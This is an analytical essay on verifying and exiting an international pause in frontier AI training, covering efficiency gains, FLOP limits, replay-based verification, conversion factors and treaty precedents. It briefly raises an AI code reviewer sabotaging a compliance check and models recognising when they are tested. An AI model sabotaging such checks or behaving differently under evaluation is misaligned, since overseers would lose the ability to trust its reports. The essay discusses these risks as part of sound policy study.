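Past rates of discovery come from a period when people did nearly all the research. In a November 2026 study of Anthropic, METR attributed most of a recent acceleration in the company's capability scores to AI help, which suggests that this is changing. Fist and colleagues are more cautious. They think the evidence supports rapid progress towards automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this will speed up capability gains.

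Most proposals for a halt would let existing AI systems keep helping with research. *The Closing Window*, also by Barnett, warns that a model good enough to do AI research could then produce rapid progress in methods without anyone training a larger model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

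This makes the timing of the halt important. *AI breakout time*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that each new frontier model speeds up work on its successor, so a rule-breaker would need less time to make the same further advance if states stopped at a higher capability. The same applies to lawful research. If the halt had begun with the models of 2023, people would have had to find new methods largely by themselves, but a halt now would leave them with assistants that can complete week-long tasks.

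An AI researcher still has to test its ideas. It can write code, check mathematics and read published papers without training anything, but if large experiments are the bottleneck, more researchers will only produce more untested methods. METR observed the acceleration at a company with enormous computing resources, so the speedup would probably be smaller under a strict limit on experiments.

States could also restrict how existing models are used. Anthropic plans to test a weaker restriction on itself, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors' capabilities, and Dario Amodei suggests that a law should start with 60 to 90 days. A treaty could extend the waiting period to the whole halt, but people could still run openly available models on their own machines.

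### People and money

Research would slow much more if states banned it, as the MIRI draft proposes. Scher expects criminal penalties, social stigma and the loss of investment to cut total effort on frontier AI research to about 1% to 10% of its level before the agreement. He calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. Progress might not fall in proportion to effort.

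A common assumption is that the pace of research grows with the square root of the resources put into it, because extra researchers and experiments partly duplicate each other. On that assumption, 1% to 10% of the former effort would give about 10% to 32% of the former pace. If methods had been improving tenfold a year, an 18-month halt would then accumulate gains of 1.4x to 3x instead of 32x. The smaller gains would be far easier to manage, but the estimate combines a guess about effort with an assumption about returns, and a few secret projects with good AI assistance could exceed it.

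Without a ban on efficiency research, a halt would reduce research effort less. Investors might lose interest if nobody could train a larger model, but a fixed end date would give them a reason to stay. Companies could also keep selling small models throughout the halt, and better methods would make these cheaper to train.

A recent delay at Anthropic shows how a company behaves when it expects to resume soon. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had meant to begin pre-training its next flagship model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, to strengthen its safeguards. It moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and plans to move more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it.

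Methods would become about 1.3 times as efficient in six weeks if research continued at full speed and efficiency improved tenfold a year. The delay is too short, and too much under the company's own control, to show what would happen over several years. It does show that research can continue during a pause in large-scale training, even at a company that wants to slow down.

### How efficiency gains limit the length of a halt

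Accumulated efficiency gains also affect how long states can maintain a halt. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, because better methods let people train dangerous models on ever smaller clusters, until some clusters are too small to monitor.

The table estimates how long it would take for better methods to let somebody train a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra in the same number of months on far fewer chips of the same kind. It starts from 100,000 chips because William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, said in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months.

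| Yearly efficiency gain | Until 1,000 chips are enough | Until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 8.7 years | 16.5 years |
| 3x | 4.2 years | 8 years |
| 10x | 2 years | 3.8 years |
| 60x | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

Nobody knows whether a model like Astra is above or below the level that should worry a treaty's parties. If dangerous models need ten times as much compute as Astra, the calculated times grow by one year if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and by about two years if it improves threefold. The calculation also assumes that a method that works on 100,000 chips works on 16, although a small cluster may not have enough memory for a large model.

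Lower training thresholds also increase the range of hardware that states must track. Koopmanschap and Barten say secret factories cannot make frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex. As the threshold falls, simpler chips are enough to break the rules, and secret factories become feasible. States would then have to track chip-making equipment as well as the chips.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, analyses a different pressure, the growth of computing power while training is on hold. Gan models two rival countries, one six months ahead of the other, that stop capability research for 36 months but continue safety research. Total compute doubles every six months throughout, and the pace of research grows with its square root. The capability gap stays fixed, but the follower would need 12 months to close it if it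 secretly broke the agreement at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it did so after a year and 5.7 months after two.

The leader has less and less time to notice and respond, so the parties need more monitoring to make cheating unattractive. Gan writes the requirement as

m ≥ ξ / w

where m is the rate at which monitoring would expose a cheater, in findings per month, w is the response time in months, and ξ measures how tempting cheating is compared with complying. With Gan's chosen values, ξ is 0.383. Cooperation is worth 1.5 units more to each country than racing, and monitoring costs 27 units for each monthly finding, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. The two conditions meet when w is 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, deterring a cheater costs more than the agreement is worth to either side.

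The date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the date moves to month 25.5. If they are equally capable and a 12-month lead would be decisive, it falls to month 12.4. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and describes the 18.9 months as a result for the stated inputs, not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. In a variant that uses the scenario's much higher risk of catastrophe, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the threat to resume the race is not believable.

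In Gan's model, compute grows only through extra chips, since both countries have stopped improving their methods. If illegal or loosely restricted research continued, cooperation would probably end sooner. Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year. If methods also improved fourfold a year, and if this helped a secret programme as much as extra chips would, effective compute would double every three months. With compute growing at that rate, cooperation in Gan's model ends at month 10.9.

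In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause, which would stop the growth in chips that drives this clock. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Some of these would have a model's architecture and parameters built into the circuits. States would track the older chips and gradually retire them. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, say such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

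That condition is hard to meet. If efficiency tripled every year, training would be 59,000 times as efficient after ten years, and two chips could do the work of Astra's 100,000. The same run would still need 1,000 chips after a decade only if efficiency improved by no more than about 1.6x a year. The most sceptical estimate for recent years, when laboratories had more compute than ever, is roughly that rate. In the English version of their article, published by Mint, the three authors accept that cheating could become easier to hide as training algorithms improve.

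The plan would itself slow efficiency improvement, which is the best argument for a figure near 1.6x. Holliday told Nautilus that chips limited to inference would stop both people and existing models from training new ones, so AI systems could propose methods but would have little hardware to test them on. The proposed "scientific preserves" would be an exception, allowing research on training-capable chips under international governance. Research there would be declared and transparent, so the parties could see new methods as they appeared, but every government with access would learn them too.

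### The first step compared with later ones

Whether the first step out of a halt hides the largest jump in effective compute depends on the pace of research during the halt. People often assume it does, because the longest period of unseen progress comes before that step. Suppose methods improved tenfold a year before an 18-month halt, and the parties then raise the raw limit fourfold. Effective compute at the limit would rise about 126-fold if that pace continued during the halt, but only fourfold if methods stopped improving.

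| Pace of research during the halt, compared with before | Accumulated gain | Effective size of the first step |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 32x | 126x |
| Half | 5.6x | 22x |
| A third | 3.2x | 13x |
| A tenth | 1.4x | 6x |

If research then returns to its old pace and the next gate comes six months later, methods will have improved 3.2x, and another fourfold increase in raw FLOP will be a 13x step in effective compute. The first step is larger than later ones only if research kept more than a third of its former speed during the halt. Under a strict research ban, the later steps could be larger. Experiments, investment and AI assistance would all return at once, and if they doubled the old pace, each fourfold increase in FLOP would be a step of about 40x.

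Large efficiency gains can accumulate during a long halt even if research slows sharply. At a tenth of its old pace, research would improve efficiency only 1.4x over 18 months, but 10x over a decade. At a third of the old pace, the gain over a decade would be more than 2,000x. A hardwired ten-year pause would therefore need a much more careful exit than a short halt, even if it held research back very effectively.

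The first step is also the hardest to size, because the parties would have no recent large run to compare it with. At later steps, they can see how much more the last models improved than the increase in raw FLOP would explain. If efficiency improved 3x in six months, they can lower the next raw FLOP limit to compensate, or take the next step after three months, when the gain should be about 1.7x. They may prefer to lower the limit, because shorter intervals leave evaluators less time.

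The first run after the halt may not show all the efficiency gains made during it. Developers will probably leave out methods they have not tested at scale, and some methods help more as runs get larger. A modest gain at the first gate could therefore mean either that efficiency improved little during the halt or that much of the improvement will appear only in larger runs. Before the second and third steps, the parties should ask developers to repeat their comparisons at the new size, adding the methods they left out, and count any further gain as part of the next increase.

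## What states could verify under each unit

Asking developers to repeat their efficiency comparisons at each gate helps only if inspectors can check the results. The unit determines how much inspectors would have to see.

| Unit of the step | What inspectors need to see | What the developer may give away |
|---|---|---|
| Raw FLOP | The chips, how long they ran and what they ran | The size and schedule of its computing |
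| Raw FLOP with frozen methods | Also the code and data, to compare with the approved list | Its training recipe |
| Effective compute | Also runs that compare its method with the reference method | The recipe and how much better it is |
| Capability | The partly trained and finished models, with enough computing power to test them properly | Possibly the model itself |

The last column assumes that human inspectors read everything. Much of the recent research on verification tries to avoid that.

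*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, divides verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips are as described and checking that there are no undeclared ones. The second task includes finding undeclared computing sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be the first part of enforcement to become impractical as dangerous training needs less compute. That problem affects all four units, but they differ in what inspectors must do at the declared sites.

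### Counting the operations

Inspectors can sometimes verify a raw FLOP limit without knowing anything about the training. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s running at half speed take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so at full speed they would take one year. About 190 H100s therefore cannot exceed that limit in a month, whatever they run. Inspectors would only have to count the chips and make sure that nobody continued the same run the month after. A site with 1,000 H100s could do five times the limit in a month, so inspectors there would also need to know how much of the chips' time went into the run.

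Ansari rated 20 hardware-level verification mechanisms in April 2026 and counts simple ones, such as on-site inspection, cloud companies' billing records and coarse power monitoring, as ready to use. Software that classifies what chips are doing has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the users were cooperative. Nobody has systematically tested such software against people trying to fool it.

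A meter on the chip would be more direct. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. No one has built a working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter. Ansari cites an estimate that one would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. An 18-month halt would therefore end before most chips had one, even if work began on the first day.

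Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that could overlap. Three use technology, namely security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a cheat would have to evade all of them. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until researchers have made substantial progress.

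They also had in mind large projects that use thousands of chips for months. The first steps out of a halt like MIRI's would be smaller. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 H100s about 12 days at half speed, while a run of 2.6 × 10^26, four fourfold steps later, would take 10,000 of them ten months. Tools designed for the later steps may not be precise enough for the early ones.

Work published since then has partly filled in some of the technical layers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway device that records a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides can trust. Someone would still have to work out whether the recordings fit the declared run.

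To use power readings, inspectors could repeat the declared work on their own chips, measure the energy it takes and compare that with the site's consumption. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the energy used per operation depends on the chip, its internal software and its cooling, so the energy measured on the inspectors' chips is an imperfect guide to what the site should use. The paper also acknowledges that no verifier can carry out this check today.

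### Replaying parts of a run

Inspectors who know the FLOP count still have to confirm that the developer ran the code it declared. The leading idea is to repeat small parts of the run. The developer declares the code, the data and its order, and the random numbers used. At regular intervals during training, it saves a snapshot of the model and sends inspectors a hash, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the snapshot later. Afterwards, the inspectors pick some intervals, rerun the training from the snapshot at the start of each, and compare the result with the next snapshot.

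Inspectors are likely to catch cheating by repeating a small random sample of intervals, because the developer cannot know which ones they will pick. Suppose the run has 10,000 intervals and the developer departed from its declaration in 5% of them. Repeating 60 random intervals, or 0.6% of the run, gives a 95% chance of hitting at least one of those. If the developer cheated in only 1% of the intervals, inspectors would need to repeat about 300, or 3% of the run, for the same chance. That is worth the extra compute, because a little undeclared fine-tuning can add a lot of capability.

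Several groups have built prototypes. *Training Witnesses* (Liu, 2026) combines occasional replay with quick tests of the model's behaviour at different points in training. The method can also show whether a particular piece of data was in the training set. It added little work for the trainer on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Llama 3.1-405B is about 200 times as large as the largest model tested.

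Most of these systems assume the checker may see a great deal. In *OVIG* (2026), the model's owner publishes the starting model, the dataset and the training rules before the run. *ReplayAudit* (2026) also has the developer disclose the training state to the auditor, and leaves a private version to later work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) is better suited to secret training methods. It repeats selected blocks of the computation inside a protected area of a chip and compares the results with the developer's records.

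A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone followed a procedure, without revealing the private inputs. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hides the training examples and the model updates, and reveals only hashes, budgets and whether the training followed its rules. It covers a limited kind of fine-tuning. Ansari reports that Shavit, who developed an early scheme for checking training, thinks such proofs take too much computation for full training runs.

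Many of these prototypes are for customers who pay someone else to fine-tune a model. A state has far more at stake than a careless contractor and far greater means to interfere with the equipment, so a method that works commercially may fail in a treaty. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and only three include replay of declared work.

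Replay can't detect an efficiency gain, however well it works, because a developer that declares a method ten times as efficient and then uses it will pass every replay. Replay does give inspectors confidence that the code and data they examined produced the model, and any estimate of the conversion factor depends on that.

### Finding an efficiency gain in a declared run

Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms is the fullest list of ways to look for new methods. Eight concern covert projects, twelve concern declared organisations, five concern the use of declared chips, and three aim to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. He marks five, such as educating researchers about the rules, as useful but not verification in the usual sense. He ranks the mechanisms within each group by an informal judgment of costs and benefits.

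Scher wrote for a ban on research, so most of his mechanisms are meant to detect any new research. An inspector who has to measure the size of an escalation step also needs to know how much that research adds to effective compute.

Scher proposes that an AI system read all the code at high-risk organisations, possibly along with experiment logs and research documents, and report only what bears on compliance. For example, it might report that a program contains a novel training algorithm without describing the algorithm. That report is enough under a whitelist, where any unlisted technique is a violation. But setting an allowance in effective compute requires a number, which inspectors can't get just by reading code.

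A review could still save inspectors a great deal of work. If a run's code and data match those of the last approved run, the conversion factor has not changed, so inspectors would only have to measure it for runs that the review flagged.

Scher has two reservations about such reviews. Outside inspectors must be able to confirm that the right review takes place every time, and the AI reviewer must be skilled, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the check. Replay would help with the first problem by linking the reviewed code to the finished model. The second is harder because a developer with an unreported method has reason to mislead the reviewer, unlike the companies that already use AI to find bugs and security flaws in code.

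Scher considers the review of training runs for new methods the most valuable mechanism for declared chips. It can work even if inspectors miss the research itself, because someone who found a better method illegally would want to use it in a large run, and inspectors would be watching the largest clusters. The review could also reveal efficiency gains from lawful research that a laboratory has not reported.

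Reviewing the data is harder and probably more important, since better data seems to have helped small runs more than better recipes did. Scher cites 2023 proposals for proving which data went into a model, but says they need more work before inspectors could use them. Even with such proof, the parties would have to decide what counts as an improvement in data. Scher suggests limiting how much of the data AI systems generate, which models may generate it, or which subjects it covers. Liu's tool could help enforce a list of approved datasets, since it can show that a run used nothing else, but it would not show how good an unlisted dataset was.

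So inspectors will at some point need paired runs of the old and new methods, ideally at a facility that neither side controls alone. Ansari reports that Shavit suggested a neutral cluster, trusted by both parties, for replaying declared training. Baker and colleagues' list of things still to be built includes small clusters that rival states could jointly secure. Neither suggestion was about measuring efficiency, but such a facility could also be used for that. The developer would bring in its code and data, inspectors from both sides would guard the facility, and only the conversion factor would be released.

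Such a cluster could be small. A run of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's limit, takes about 12 days on 100 H100s at half speed, so a pair of runs would take a little over three weeks. The differences between clusters that make power comparisons unreliable should matter less here, because cooling affects how much energy a chip uses but not how well the model learns.

The last check is to test models after training. If compute and methods are both supposed to stay fixed, a new model that scores much higher than its predecessors suggests that one of them has changed. Under a limit measured in effective compute, a model that clearly beat its forecast would suggest that the declared factor was too low. Scher recommends this check when inspectors can see little of the development process, though they would still need access to the model.

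He concludes that a surprising score can show only that inspectors should look further. Researchers have no strong basis for predicting capabilities from compute, data and methods, so it is hard to say which gains are unexplained. Models that recognise when they are being tested add to the uncertainty.

The available tools are at very different stages.

| Tool | Stage | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
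| Inspectors, billing records, site power meters | In use | FLOP, roughly |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | In use in other fields | Any unit |
| Software that recognises AI training | Tested on cooperative users | FLOP |
| Replay of training intervals | Prototypes, up to 2 billion parameters in Liu's tests | That the declared code and data are the real ones |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prototypes for limited fine-tuning | The same, without showing the data |
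| Tamper-resistant meters and traffic recorders | Designs | FLOP |
| AI review of code for new methods | Proposed, though similar tools find bugs | Whether the conversion factor may have changed |
| Review of data for improvements | Proposed | Whether the conversion factor may have changed |
| Paired runs on a neutral cluster | Proposed in part | The size of the conversion factor |

Nearly all the verification tools now in use help to count FLOP, while those that would help verify the factor for converting FLOP to effective compute are still proposals. This is a serious argument against using effective compute in a treaty that has to start soon, but a weaker one against using it for a step several years away, if states pay for the missing tools during the halt.

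Scher is uncertain how easy it would be to verify a research ban. He thinks some of the 28 mechanisms may prove undesirable on closer inspection, and warns that governments could misuse them for surveillance, political repression or the suppression of legitimate research. These dangers are smallest under a rule that requires counting only chips and the hours they run.

### Proving efficiency without giving it away

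An inspector who learns why a method is efficient can take that knowledge home. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this in their draft treaty by requiring inspectors to read code and data on site, where their access is logged and they may not remove storage devices. These rules protect a dataset of many terabytes much better than they protect an idea, and Scher notes in his later paper that the secrets behind better algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure.

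The draft also requires the agency to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, so that both can check compliance for themselves. The drafters list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. That risk is tolerable under a whitelist of old methods, because inspectors would mostly see techniques that predate the halt, but under effective compute they would have to examine each side's newest methods.

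This burden falls most heavily on whoever is ahead, because the leader would have to reveal the source of its lead and would get a smaller allowance as a result. A laboratory with ordinary methods reveals little by proving that they are ordinary. The difference matters because a treaty needs the leader's consent more than anyone else's.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the defence publication *War on the Rocks*, applies long-standing arms-control research on this conflict to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Daley argues that the evidence that reassures one side also exposes the other. A state that fears exposure restricts what it shows, so its rival becomes less sure of its compliance and asks for more access, which makes the first state more fearful. Better analysis by AI can make this worse, because software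 that is good at spotting a forbidden run is also good at working out a rival's plans from harmless records.

Even under a raw FLOP count, records of chip numbers and use could show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. These are facts about industrial capacity, and intelligence agencies can estimate many of them anyway. A rival that learns a training method, by contrast, can use it the same week.

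Daley's remedy is a design rule he calls filterability. Inspectors should be able to extract the answer about compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks. He calls it "conjecture" whether any of this would work against a hostile state.

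The conversion factor is a particularly hard case for filterability because the factor itself is revealing. Suppose the limit is 2 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute and a perfectly private process finds that a laboratory's method is six times as efficient as the reference. The laboratory may then use 3.3 × 10^23 raw FLOP. Anyone who sees that allowance can divide the limit by it and get six. A rival that does so has not learned the method, but it now knows that a sixfold improvement exists, roughly how far behind it is, and that the search is worth the money.

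Rounding would hide part of this. If the parties rounded every factor up to the next power of two, the laboratory would get a factor of 8 and an allowance of 2.5 × 10^23. Outsiders would learn only that its true factor was between 4 and 8. The laboratory's run would be 25% smaller than without rounding, and rounding would never shrink a run by more than half.

A treaty could also let developers keep their methods secret if they accepted a high default factor. If the default were 32, which is what tenfold yearly progress would produce over an 18-month halt, the same laboratory could train with about 6 × 10^22 raw FLOP without showing anyone its code. It would give up a little over four fifths of its allowance. The default would appeal most to a laboratory whose true factor was above 32, since it could use more effective compute than the treaty allowed, so the parties would have to set the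 default near the top of what they thought possible. The rule might still be worth having, because a state that refused all paired runs could join the treaty on strict terms instead of staying out.

Capability limits raise the same conflict more directly, because the secret at risk is the model itself, and a rival that copied it would have everything the training had achieved. Inspectors could send test questions to a model that stayed on the developer's machines, but they would need proof that this was the model the run produced. They could also test the model inside protected hardware. When Ansari reviewed that option in April 2026, however, the H100's protected mode did not yet work across several chips at once, and large models need many chips.

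### A nuclear limit with a disputed conversion

Daley's last warning is that governments decide politically how much verification is enough. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no measurement justified either number. The talks failed, and the treaty that the two governments signed that year did not ban underground tests.

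Their next attempt at underground testing gave them a problem much like that of effective compute. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither side could observe the other's yields directly. Each recorded the seismic waves from a distant test, worked out their magnitude and converted it into a yield with a formula of this kind:

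magnitude = a + b × log10(yield)

The constant a depends on the rock. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbed more of the waves than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion of the same yield produced a stronger signal from the Soviet site. An analyst who used a Nevada formula for Soviet tests would overestimate their yields. If, for illustration, b is 0.75 and the sites differ by 0.3 units of magnitude, the estimate is too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a lawful test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 380.

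During the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the conversion was at fault. The treaty provided for an exchange of geological data and the yields of some past tests, which could have settled the argument, but only once both sides had ratified it. The US Senate had not approved ratification, partly because of doubts about verification.

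The deadlock eased in 1988, when the two governments carried out a joint experiment with one explosion at each site. Teams from both countries measured the yield with instruments placed close to each explosion, so they could compare it with the seismic estimate. The treaty came into force in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed, with a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests.

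Paired runs on a neutral cluster would calibrate the conversion from raw FLOP to effective compute, much as the joint experiment calibrated how rock at the test site carried seismic waves. The AI case is harder because a test site's geology stays the same, so one good calibration lasts, but the conversion factor changes with every new training method. A state could also lose an advantage by revealing its training methods, whereas the Soviet Union lost no military advantage when foreigners learned about its geology.

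The test-ban case also shows that delaying calibration can do harm, but the AI parties could avoid such a delay. American and Chinese teams could each measure the factor for methods that are already public, such as the 2020 and 2022 recipes for dividing compute between parameters and data, and then compare results without exposing anything secret. Daley wants this joint testing to begin before negotiating positions harden. He notes that scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

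The parties would also learn from a few such exercises how much two honest teams disagree about the same method, which they don't know now. If the teams typically differed by 25%, a treaty could not treat a 25% excess as proof of cheating, and each run's allowance would need at least that much margin.

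## Who would set and revise the conversion factor

Even if American and Chinese teams measured the same training method and got nearly the same result, someone would still have to convert it into a limit. Suppose the parties halt training above 10^24 FLOP for one year and then want the next step to allow four times the effective compute. If the office in charge decides that methods became three times as efficient during the year, the raw limit rises by a third, to 1.33 × 10^24 FLOP. If it decides on a factor of ten, the limit falls by 60%, to 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Researchers have published estimates that would support either factor.

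If the office sets the factor at 3 and the true factor is 10, the first run after the halt is a 13-fold step. If it sets the factor at 10 and the true factor is 3, the step is only 1.2-fold. A government that lost the argument about how large the step should be could reopen it by disputing the factor, and fewer people would notice.

### Powers that governments already have

The European Union has the clearest legal power to revise a compute threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware, so that they "reflect the state of the art". The Commission can do this with a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time.

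Heim and Koessler criticize the wording because more efficient hardware affects how many companies a threshold covers, but not how dangerous their models are. They also object that the article leaves out better knowledge of which models are risky. They read the Act as aimed at models at or above the frontier at any given time, so the threshold should rise as the frontier advances. An office running a staged exit would usually need to lower a raw FLOP limit instead, to offset better methods.

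The Commission has been slow to use the power. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold still reflected the technology of 2023, and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one. The Act requires the Commission to act "when necessary" but sets no deadline for deciding whether action is necessary.

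Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, defended the Act's ability to keep up and pointed to the advice the Commission gets from a scientific panel of 60 experts. The Commission was then reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to questions about their safety and security measures. It has been able to fine companies since August 2026. Companies answer because they want to sell in Europe, but a treaty office could not shut them out of a market.

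President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and told the Secretary of Commerce to update it regularly, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. It gave no method for doing so. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended both the threshold and the secretary's power under the order to update it. A conversion factor that depends on one government's executive order could be revoked in the same way after an election, so the parties would have to write into the treaty which office sets the factor and what powers it has.

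### How the MIRI draft changes its limits

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no conversion factor, but its procedure for changing FLOP thresholds could serve the same purpose. The Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that inspects training runs, serves a four-year term, renewable once. The Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, appoints and can dismiss the Director-General, and it funds the agency.

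Ordinarily, the agency proposes a change and either Council member can veto it. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it by consensus.

The consensus rule is meant to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It does protect against a vote to loosen them, but a raw FLOP limit also becomes looser in effect when methods improve, and the rule then lets a single government block a correction. Suppose the Director-General learns of a technique that doubles efficiency and responds by halving the limit from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If one government refuses to confirm the change thirty days later, the limit returns to 10^24. A developer with 1,000 H100s could then finish a run at twice the intended effective compute in about 12 days.

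Some details of the emergency power would need more work before anyone relied on them. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General may reissue an emergency change after it lapses. According to the commentary, the agency's decisions are subject to a veto by any Council member, but it is unclear whether a member could cancel an emergency change during the thirty days. The power also seems meant for tightening, but the text does not limit it to that.

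The agency's tests of permitted models would at least give it evidence for estimating a field-wide factor. The Council would call all parties together to review the agreement only every three years, and the drafters concede that this may not be often enough for AI.

### One number or two

Heim and Koessler describe two ways to keep a threshold current. Regulators can fix a value and revise it, as the EU and the United States chose to do, or write a rule that moves it automatically. Either way, they will have conflicting reasons to move it. Better algorithms make small runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but they also bring more small developers under the rules. A threshold that regulators set out of caution should also rise as they learn which models are harmless.

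Some of these reasons are for researchers to assess, namely how much more efficient training has become, while governments should decide how much risk to accept and how many small companies to burden. A single raw limit combines all these judgments in one number, so outsiders cannot tell why it changed. If the limit stays at 10^24 FLOP for a year, the office that sets it may have found no efficiency gains, or it may have found a threefold gain and decided, without saying so, to allow a threefold increase in effective compute.

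When steps are measured in effective compute, governments set the limit and researchers set the factor that converts it to raw FLOP. A government that wants a larger step then has to ask for one openly. Separating the decisions is an advantage even if the factor is rough, and it suggests giving the factor to a scientific panel and the limit to a political council.

### Ozone and greenhouse gases

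Governments have used conversion factors in treaties for decades. The *Montreal Protocol* of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. Halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, has a potential of 10, while the related halon-1211 has 3. A tonne of halon-1301 uses up as much of a country's halon allowance as 3.3 tonnes of halon-1211.

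The parties can change these potentials, and the limits themselves, by a quick procedure called adjustment. Scientific panels first assess the evidence. The secretariat sends any proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote. Originally that majority also had to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals. A 1990 amendment, published on the United Nations Environment Programme's ozone site, replaced this condition with separate majorities among the developing countries that have special terms under the protocol and among the other parties.

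An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including any that voted against it, whereas an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties used the adjustment procedure to change Annex E, which covers the pesticide methyl bromide, and the notes to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* state that a change takes effect six months after the parties receive notice of it. At Copenhagen in November 1992 the parties adopted both kinds of change. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the adjustments became binding on all parties the following September, without national ratification.

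*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* tightened the limit on a group of substitute chemicals just by replacing the words "three point one" with "two point eight". A treaty office should be able to revise a conversion factor the same way, by changing a number in an annex that the parties have agreed in advance to accept.

The ozone treaty's task was also easier because a chemical's ozone-depleting potential is a property of its molecules. Any competent laboratory can study it, the manufacturer cannot hide it, and revisions reflect better knowledge of a chemical that has not changed. Training methods, by contrast, keep changing, and their owners keep them secret. The treaty's voting rule would not transfer well either. In a council of two states, a vote could not resolve a disagreement, and in a larger one, neither the United States nor China is likely to let a majority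 of other countries decide how much its companies may train.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 revised its conversion factors more cautiously. It adds up greenhouse gases by their global warming potentials, which compare each gas with carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the first commitment period, from 2008 to 2012. By then the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, had raised its estimate to 25. The parties kept using 21 because a revision applies only to commitment periods adopted after it. They used 25 in the second period.

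The rule is fair to governments. A country that planned its cuts around one figure should not miss its target because scientists later found a better one. For five years, the rule kept countries using a number that was about 16% too low, but an error of that size is tolerable in a climate treaty. Countries can also make up for excess emissions with deeper cuts later, whereas a developer cannot make up for training a model that is too strong by training a weaker one the next year.

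The figure of 21 for methane measures its warming over 100 years. Over 20 years, the same IPCC assessment put the figure at 56, because methane breaks down quickly and does most of its harm early. The choice of period was not a scientific one, and governments chose 100 years. The parties to a halt would likewise have to decide which capability tests the factor should refer to before any panel could calculate it.

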